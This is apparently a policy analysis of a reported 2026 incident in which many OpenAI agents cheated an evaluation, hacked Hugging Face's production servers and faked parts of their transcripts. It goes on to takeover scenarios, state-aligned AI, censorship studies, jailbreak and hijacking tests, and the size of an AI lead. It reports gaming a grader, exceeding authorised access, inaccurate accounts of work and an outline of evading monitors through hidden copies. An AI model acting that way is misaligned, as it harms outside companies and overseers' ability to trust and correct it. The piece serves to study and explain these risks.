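In August, OpenAI and three outside investigators published separate accounts of what followed. Two of the investigators were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the models'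 chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, so the investigators could often see what an agent was trying to do.

Many of the tasks were impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a note asking for ideas in a software store all the agents could reach. Other agents answered, and over the next few days about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board.

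Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not use this method because they expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. But OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool a grader that didn't exist. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the others. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts at the test, because the results would help the rest. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the grading. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

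OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged agents misusing the same software store in another ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. One reasoned that hacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Earlier accounts had made the agents' conduct look fairly innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models might not even have considered their work cheating, and a Hugging Face employee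 who helped write the company's own account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person, though it probably joined in the hacking. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

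The investigators also had an AI label the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that started attacking in the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. According to the labels, 97 agents cited getting access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 cited getting infrastructure or passwords that the group could share, and 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

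OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues say the main motive was understanding the grader for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Stealing answers is ordinary cheating, but studying the grader to deceive it is closer to working against one's overseers.

At least 20% of the agents also expressed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to fake parts of them. The fakes that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader rather than people. That finding is uncertain because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators couldn't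 rule out that it had misled them. Officials trying to establish how misaligned a leading AI was would have the same difficulty, and that AI would be far more capable than these models.

### How the models learned to do it

OpenAI traced much of this conduct to training, which rewards models for completing tasks. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time. The page had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time. Both agents received the reward.

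Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the agent also increasingly probed systems it should not have touched. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. All of this could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting it, because the company wanted models that persist with hard problems, and some of the problems could be solved only by breaking the rules.

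The same difficulty appeared in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

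Neither article gives any rates, so we can't tell from them how much worse the model was than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its actions to the people it was working for, which is more worrying than anything in the July incident, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to deceive an automated grader. Some of the inaccuracy may have been poor reporting rather than deliberate deception.

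The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks.

### Overreach, or early signs of long-term goals

On this evidence, the frontier models of 2026 cheat and overreach on a large scale, breaking rules they understand in order to finish the tasks people give them. Nobody has shown that any of these models has a long-term goal of its own, though people who have studied the July incident disagree about how close it came to showing one.

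Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more alarmed. In the publicly known cases from six months earlier, a single agent would edit a test to make it pass, or open an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted many of them, and those near the end of their run passed their notes on to others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from those earlier cases to "full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she has in mind starts inside an AI company. Agents would set up copies of themselves that the company doesn't know about, weaken the systems meant to catch them and bring later models over to their side. She expects agents to be capable of setting up such copies within six months.

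Her percentage is an impression, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. But several agents ruined their own chances in order to help strangers, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own test.

There is a less alarming explanation for the self-sacrifice. Many of the volunteers had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and believed the grader would fail them whatever they did, so they were giving up very little. One volunteer that still had a large budget reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its own prospects were probably close to zero. OpenAI also trains its models to work together when it gives them a tool for it, and they may have carried that habit over to the message board.

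A reader replying to Cotra suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the system was trying very hard to complete a task, and sending messages, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten likewise quoted a line calling the incident a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

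The way the attack ended supports this view, because a schemer that had just broken into a major company would probably have tried harder to keep its access. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running. Several noted that their passwords no longer worked, and either decided to wait or posted the news for the others.

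A test that OpenAI ran afterwards is less persuasive. It showed that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", which required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. One would expect such a drop if the usual instructions keep the models in bounds, but also if a model behaves well when it has reason to think someone is watching. The fictional safety team in AI 2027 likewise can't tell whether Agent-1 is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things that its makers can check.

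The task-bound reading fits the July evidence better. The agents wrote openly about cheating, hacking and faking records, apparently without expecting anyone to grade their reasoning. If they had also had long-term plans, these would probably have appeared somewhere in the 1,300 transcripts. Cotra agrees that they weren't pursuing long-term plans, but worries that they easily could have if they had been trying to fool people instead of a grader. The investigation did not cover whether they would have gone further in other circumstances.

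A leading AI with the faults of the 2026 models would still take orders, so its state could use it against the rival, but there would be a serious risk that it would start something nobody had ordered. The leader in a real race would be more capable than these models, and training that rewards successful cheating could make it more misaligned. About 1,200 of the July agents also found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. A similar failure would matter a great deal if a later model turned out to be a schemer, because researchers might need to keep its copies apart to catch it, as they do with Agent-4 in AI 2027.

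## What it means for an AI to be aligned to its state

The weaker AI is aligned to its state in the sense that it reliably does what the people who govern that state want. This definition works as long as those people agree with each other and can reach the AI. During a war between AIs, they might be divided and unable to reach it.

### Whose orders the AI follows

"Those who govern" could be the head of state, the ruling party, or the officials who type the instructions. Some people would say that a state's AI should serve the law or the population instead. These AIs would be hard to tell apart in quiet times, when they would all run the same power grid and study the same satellite photographs, but they could act differently in an emergency.

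Suppose the president dies and two politicians claim the office. Or suppose a president who won a fair election orders the AI to help him shut down parliament and arrest the judges, or to fire on protesters. He might also order a missile strike on the leading state when the AI expects nuclear retaliation to destroy his own country.

| The AI answers to | Disputed succession | Coup ordered by the lawful leader | Order to kill civilians | Order that would ruin the state |
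|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of state | Has no master until someone wins | Helps | Obeys | Warns him, then obeys |
| The ruling party | Follows the party leadership, unless the party splits | Helps if the party backs the leader | Obeys if the party approves | Refuses if the party objects |
| The law | Follows the rules of succession, if they are clear | Refuses | Refuses, unless the law allows it | Obeys if the order is lawful |
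| The officials at the keyboard | Obeys whoever controls the data centre | Helps if the officials go along | Obeys if the officials pass the order on | Obeys if the officials pass the order on |
| The population | Backs whoever most people would choose | Refuses, unless most people want the coup | Refuses, unless most people want the victims dead | Refuses |

An AI that obeys the law looks like the safest option, and it would handle the coup well. But a president may be able to start a ruinous war legally, and a parliament can legalise a massacre before anyone carries it out. The AI would also need to judge which laws count. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) shows that safety-trained language models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. If the state's AI did the same, a general who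 seized the presidency could publish a few decrees, and the AI would refuse to help people resist him.

If an AI obeys whoever is at the keyboard, rival claimants in a disputed succession would each try to seize the data centre first. One check would remain, because the operators can refuse to pass on an order to fire on a crowd, as soldiers have sometimes refused to obey one. But there may be only a dozen operators, and they are easier for a president to replace than an army is.

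An AI that serves the population isn't aligned to its state, because it might disobey the government, or remove it, for the people's sake. The officials who paid for it would see it as just as misaligned as an AI that refuses their orders out of decency.

Governments have started to choose whom AI should serve. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), AI services in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and they may not produce content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. These rules are closest to making AI serve the party, since the party decides what those values are. In the United States, the company that builds the AI also has a say. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called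 this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

That dispute is the background to the closest thing to a test of the coup and the killings. In March 2026 Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, asked five leading models for help with 138 authoritarian projects, such as building a system of mass surveillance and repression. When he asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every time. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%, including one for a "Civic Responsibility Score" that punishes citizens for joining unauthorised protests.

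Then Hall presented the requests as routine programming work on software whose purpose was clearly repressive, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. So a president planning a coup might not need an AI that approves of coups, because he could ask it to speed up searches of a database that holds the judges' home addresses.

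Hall scored the answers with AI judges and had not yet checked their scores against those of human raters. The requests didn't come from any government, so DeepSeek's willingness doesn't show that it would put Beijing's orders above anyone else's.

### Following instructions or holding the state's values

Tomás B. asked what it would mean for an AGI to be aligned with "Marxism with Chinese characteristics" or "the American Constitution". Such an AI would hold the values its state professes. This is different from obeying the state's rulers, because states often don't live up to those values.

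The values a state professes can differ from the behaviour it wants from its AI. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan when asked to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the city names were changed to Chinese ones, Kimi replied that citizens in China have the right to express their opinions in accordance with the law, pointed to official channels and declined to help. An AI that sincerely held the value Kimi recited would have helped both sets of petitioners, and the Chinese Communist Party would have called it defective. Similarly, Congress last declared war in 1942, and an American AI that took the Constitution literally might refuse to bomb anyone until Congress did so again.

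The two kinds of AI would also behave differently when their rulers are mistaken. Suppose radar wrongly shows missiles coming from the leading state, and the rival state's president orders a counterattack. An AI that follows instructions would tell him that it doubts the radar, then launch if he insisted. One that held the state's values might refuse, because answering an imaginary attack would get its own people killed. But if the missiles were real and the AI was wrong, the president could overrule only the AI that follows instructions. An AI with values of its own is therefore safer only if it is right more often than its rulers and its makers gave it the values they meant to.

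The leading AI might also kill the state's rulers or cut the cables that connect them to their own AI. An AI that follows instructions could then stop, which would give every enemy a reason to cut the cables. Or it could keep carrying out its last order, and nobody could tell it that the war was over. An AI that held the state's values could go on defending the country and even negotiate a ceasefire, but with the government gone, it would in effect be governing the country.

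Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A state could leave similar instructions for its AI, though they would need to cover a kind of war that nobody has fought.

Most rulers would probably choose the AI that follows instructions, because they expect to be obeyed and don't think they will be killed. Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic suggests this.

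### Whether the weaker AI could be the aligned one

The case also assumes that the rival state succeeded at alignment while the leading state, with a better AI, failed. One possible reason is that a weaker AI is easier to oversee. The stronger AI does harder work, so its makers would be the first to lose the ability to tell good work from cheating.

How much safer a weaker rival is depends on the size of the lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American ones. A rival that far behind is roughly as capable as the leader was eight months ago. Being weaker makes it safer only if the leader became misaligned during those eight months, and the advantage runs out as the rival reaches the level at which that happened.

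The rival's makers might also have spent more on safety. In the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, commenters discuss a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a developer who spent about 5% more than short-term commercial interest required would have a reasonable chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, though the risk might still be 50%.

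Suppose each project has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If the two projects succeed or fail independently, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the leading AI is misaligned and its rival is aligned. If they use the same methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the pairing this report considers will be rarer.

They do differ, as Hall's results show, but most of the current differences count against a Chinese rival. In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026, a joint British and American evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

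These tests cover misuse by outsiders, and a model that helps criminals might still obey its government. But a developer that skimps on fairly cheap safeguards while racing to catch up has probably skimped on alignment research too. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post asked where the Chinese counterparts of METR were, and whether any Chinese laboratory had published a safety plan as detailed as those of the leading American companies. Another commenter replied with a 2024 Concordia AI report, which showed that Chinese discussion of AI safety sometimes included extinction.

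Whether a trailing developer neglects safety depends a lot on why it is behind. A developer that is short of chips has a strong reason to hurry. But one that fell behind because it stopped to check its model, like the side that slows down in *AI 202x*, has already taken the time for safety work. An authoritarian state may also care more than a company does about having an obedient AI. China already makes developers pass a security assessment before they release a public chatbot, and Pan and Xu report that 238 AI services completed the filing process in 2024. But its auditors concentrate on the models' answers about politics, which are much easier to check than how a model would behave if it controlled an army.

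#### Stolen weights

A rival state that steals the leader's weights may steal the misalignment as well. Training stores an AI's goals in the same weights as its skills, and nobody knows how to copy one without the other. The thieves might avoid this problem if they took an early version, from before the AI became misaligned. If they took a version that was already scheming, they would have to retrain an AI that was trying to keep its goals.

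Political slant offers some evidence on how well a model's traits survive when others take it over. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese framing. Versions of DeepSeek that developers had released with the refusals removed still gave answers shaped to suit the Chinese Communist Party.

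A developer can instead train a new model on an old one's answers, which is called distillation. The evidence conflicts on whether censorship carries over to the new model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship. But Albergotti's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) reports that the company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The old model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, and the new one answered that there was. CTGT tried only one pair of models and couldn't explain why the censorship didn't carry over.

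The model that training starts from may matter. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) notes that a version of R1 distilled into Meta's Llama told far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because Llama had never been censored.

A rival state that wanted the leader's skills without its goals might therefore do better to train its own model on the leader's answers than to run the stolen weights. The resulting AI would probably be weaker, and a schemer could have written those answers expecting them to be used for training. A schemer would try to preserve its goals, whereas DeepSeek's models don't try to preserve their censorship, so inheritance is probably a bigger danger than these studies suggest.

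#### Whether anyone can align a superhuman AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk for decades, would object to assuming that either country has an AI aligned to its state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for MIRI's governance team, says that nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values. Developers don't write an AI's goals. An automated process sets its weights, which can number in the trillions, and nobody can read the goals off those weights or adjust them by hand to put in better ones. Developers also haven't solved much easier problems, since current models are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, cheat on tasks and lie to users. On this view, the hardest problems will appear only in AIs so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

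Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they are giving intuitions, not a full defence. Greenblatt's estimate of 50% implies that they are too pessimistic, but it is also a judgement, and another commenter in the same thread gives a low but nonzero probability that anyone could control a superintelligence built with present methods. The July attack on Hugging Face fits MIRI's worry about easier problems, but it can't settle what will happen with more capable AIs, because nobody has built one.

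Even if MIRI is right, a misaligned leader could still face an aligned rival, but the rival would have to be well short of superhuman. A superhuman leader would then be fighting an AI at most about as capable as a person. A more even contest requires that the rival's makers solved alignment at nearly the leader's level of capability, which is most plausible if they fell behind because they were careful. An aligned rival is least plausible if it runs on weights stolen from a leader that was already misaligned.

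### How far today's models reflect their states

Researchers can't yet test whether an AI would serve its government in a war. They have measured how often models repeat what governments say and avoid subjects governments fear, and the newest work suggests that some of this comes from the language of the question alone. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when users in 16 countries asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited the country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with a similar share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when the question was in that language and 6.0% when it was in English.

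A model can pick up a government's views from its training data without its developers intending it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the country more cleanly by giving ten models 216 requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government. They reported in September 2026 that the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. The four American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

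That gap between home and abroad was measured in English. In Chinese, it shrank by about 42 percentage points, partly because the Chinese models dodged the question more often than they refused it. The study is a preprint and can't show whether regulation caused the pattern, but general caution wouldn't explain why the models treated Beijing so differently from Washington.

American models also defer to governments, though not especially to their own. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* reports that models refused 34% of requests for material criticising the authorities in five countries that punish such criticism, and 14% in five that don't. An Associated Press story about the study, published by PBS as *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), reports that Claude agreed to write a pamphlet against Donald Trump but not one against China's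 leader, the opposite of what a state would want from an AI meant to take its side.

In a peer-reviewed study from February 2026, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. In Chinese, the refusal rate was about 60% for BaiChuan, 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. No model from outside China had a rate above 2.8%. ChatGLM was the only one of the Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect, which suggests that the rules increased refusals, though its academic origins might also explain its lower rate. Some answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

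Models' answers also reflect ideology on subjects that aren't censored. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings varied with the region where each model was built. They also varied among the American models, especially on progressive values, as one would expect if the models reflect their makers more than their government. The answers date from late 2024, so newer models may differ.

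In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the CCP's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, so even the models that agreed most with the party did so only about a quarter of the time. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as American models did.

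CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the world to buy American AI, and the commerce secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the academic studies found the same tendency. CAISI tested only for Beijing's talking points, so its scores don't measure how often American models repeat Washington's.

### Official views and loyalty

A model can repeat its state's official line without being loyal to the state, just as a civil servant can recite the party line and still sell secrets. Casademunt and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects that China censors. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, so they had the facts. When asked to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model could. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025),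 an audit of DeepSeek, found that the model's written reasoning and its final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts.

It is also easy to get Chinese models to depart from the official line. In a separate set of tests, whose results are preliminary, Liu and colleagues reworded the English requests that the models had refused, and the models then complied with 74.5% of them. The models also don't always refuse in ways a government would want. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government.

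CAISI's hijacking test comes closest to measuring loyalty under pressure. Testers plant instructions in the material an agent is working on, to turn it against its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' passwords. The model that CAISI found most attached to the Chinese Communist Party's views was therefore also easy for an outsider to turn against its user. In a real contest, the outsider would be the AI in the lead, which would be much better at writing such instructions than CAISI's testers.

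An AI aligned to its state would also have to change its position when its government did. If Beijing signed a treaty recognising Taiwan's independence, an AI aligned to Beijing would immediately start defending the treaty, whereas a model that had only been trained on decades of state media would keep telling Chinese diplomats that Taiwan is part of China.

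## How large a lead decides the contest

An AI loyal to its state can still lose because it is weaker. It is hard to say how much weaker it must be to lose, partly because the usual measures of a lead differ widely for the same race.

### Four ways to measure a lead

A lead in months usually means the time since the leader had the rival's current ability. The rival may need more or less time to catch up, because it may progress at a different speed than the leader did. As the blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score. An analyst therefore has to compare the rival's model with the leading state's next better model, its next worse one, or a smooth line through the scores of all its models.

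A lead in compute can be measured as a ratio of computing power, and a lead in ability as a difference in test scores. Control of weapons and industry is harder to measure, but it determines how much an AI can do outside a data centre.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains how a country can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. The United States has better models because it is far ahead in chips. But China is better at most advanced manufacturing, and it can use a weaker AI in robots, drones and missile targeting while the better American one only answers questions in a data centre. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese models were several months or more behind, and that Beijing has national programmes for building AI into manufacturing, research and government. According to Astral Codex Ten, China's advantage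 in robots and drones would matter much less if American models became superintelligent first.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%, based on Stanford University's annual AI Index. Estimates from the same year put China about seven months behind, with a sixteenth of America's AI compute. All three figures could be right, because a percentage difference in scores can understate a difference in ability. A chess player rated 2,800 is rated only 40% higher than one rated 2,000, but would be expected to score about 99 points in 100 games against them.

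Other common indicators are weak evidence of who has the better AI. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips and memory to turn it into computing power. Qian is writing about progress in AI, but in a long war the same electricity could run arms factories.

### How far apart the two countries are

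Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of ability. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on it by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most of China's best, had been four months and 8 points behind closed models since January. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rises by 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points should take about seven months, not four. Progress comes in jumps, so a gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months.

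The gap also depends on the test. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It couldn't complete the hardest stages of attacks on known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Those stages might matter more than the average score in a war between AIs.

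Estimates from late 2026 differ on whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is shrinking or growing. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington was making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American companies were making their models harder to copy. On one widely used index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.

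ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of a seven-month American lead, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. Those two months matter here because a misaligned AI in the lead would probably appear inside a company before anyone outside could use it.

ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how ability has grown with compute, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months through distillation.

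The remaining six or seven months can matter a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from earlier in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and predicts that China will have an equally good one within months. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and argues that American policy on chips and distillation will determine which one happens. Anthropic recommends tighter limits on its Chinese competitors and would benefit from them.

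### The same six months at two speeds

If an AI's ability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is one and a half doublings, so the leader is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times as capable as its rival. That assumed rate is faster than those in Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which gives doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

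If the leader takes over AI research and speeds it up tenfold, its ability doubles about every 12 days, or 15 times in six months. When the rival, still six months behind, reaches the level at which the speed-up began, the leader is 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, times as capable.

| Lead | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 4 months | Leader's advantage if research is ten times faster |
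|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 33,000 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 1 billion times |

The right-hand column assumes that the rival hasn't yet had a speed-up. If the rival then gets the same speed-up, both AIs grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. But if the leader runs into a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the rival reaches the same limit six months later and the gap disappears. The leader may have only a few months to use its advantage. The billion in the bottom row is so large that some limit would probably have stopped the doubling long before the year was over.

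These ratios compare the AIs' abilities, not their military power. If "ability" means the length of task an AI can finish alone, an advantage of 2.8 means that the leader can do a 17-hour task and the rival only a six-hour one. If both AIs can plan an air raid in an hour, being able to do longer tasks adds almost nothing to the leader's raid. But if the leader can find a flaw in the rival state's air defences that the rival can't find and repair, it might win the war even if it scores only slightly higher on a test.

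### From a small lead to a decisive advantage

The argument that a lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage has four premises:

1. AI greatly speeds up AI research.
2. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
3. The rival can't copy the results or catch up in time.
4. Greater ability turns into physical force before the rival state can respond.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

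#### AI speeds up AI research

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If its owners made 10,000 copies, the copies would do as much raw thinking as a million researchers. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, according to the paper.

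The main objection is that researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Instant thinking would only double the speed of progress if experiments and training runs that AI can't shorten take up half the time between one model and the next, and would raise it at most tenfold if they take up a tenth. The newest training methods need a lot of computing because the model attempts each problem many times to find out what works. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now devote more than half their computing to such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

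AI researchers could design better experiments and need fewer of them, so these ceilings aren't fixed. Fist and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI progress.

#### The gains compound

Faster research doesn't guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because the easy discoveries come first. Suppose that each time the AI's ability doubles, it does twice as much research per month. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3, the one after that 2.25, and so on. The total never exceeds 16 months, however many doublings there are, so growth would keep accelerating until it met a physical limit.

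But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 4 months, 6 months, then 9 months. Progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work, and by the third doubling a six-month lead is an advantage of only about 1.6 times. In this model, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

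Nobody knows which side of the line AI research will be on. It could also cross from one side to the other, for example if new ideas came quickly until the company had no spare chips to test them on.

#### The rival can't catch up

So far, rivals have usually been able to copy the leader's advances. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Simply knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a more direct way to copy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that developers can choose their questions to copy particular skills, so a rival state could concentrate on copying the leader's hacking skills.

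In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It has since introduced defences that it says cut the data these companies get by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds.

Copying would be harder during a rapid speed-up. The leading company might not release its newest models, which would leave the rival relying mainly on spies and leaks. Copying would also need to be faster, because at ten times the normal speed of research, even a one-month delay would leave the rival two and a half doublings behind, and a seven-month delay, as with AlphaFold, would leave it more than 17 behind. The rival's own AI could shorten the delay, but it would be competing with a better AI that was trying to keep its work secret.

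#### Ability turns into force

Physical production is the slowest step. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories build more robots and factories. Even if their number doubled every year, which would be extremely fast by historical standards, a six-month head start would multiply the leader's stock by only about 1.4. China already has more robots than the United States, so a Chinese rival could be 15 doublings behind in AI research and still have more drones.

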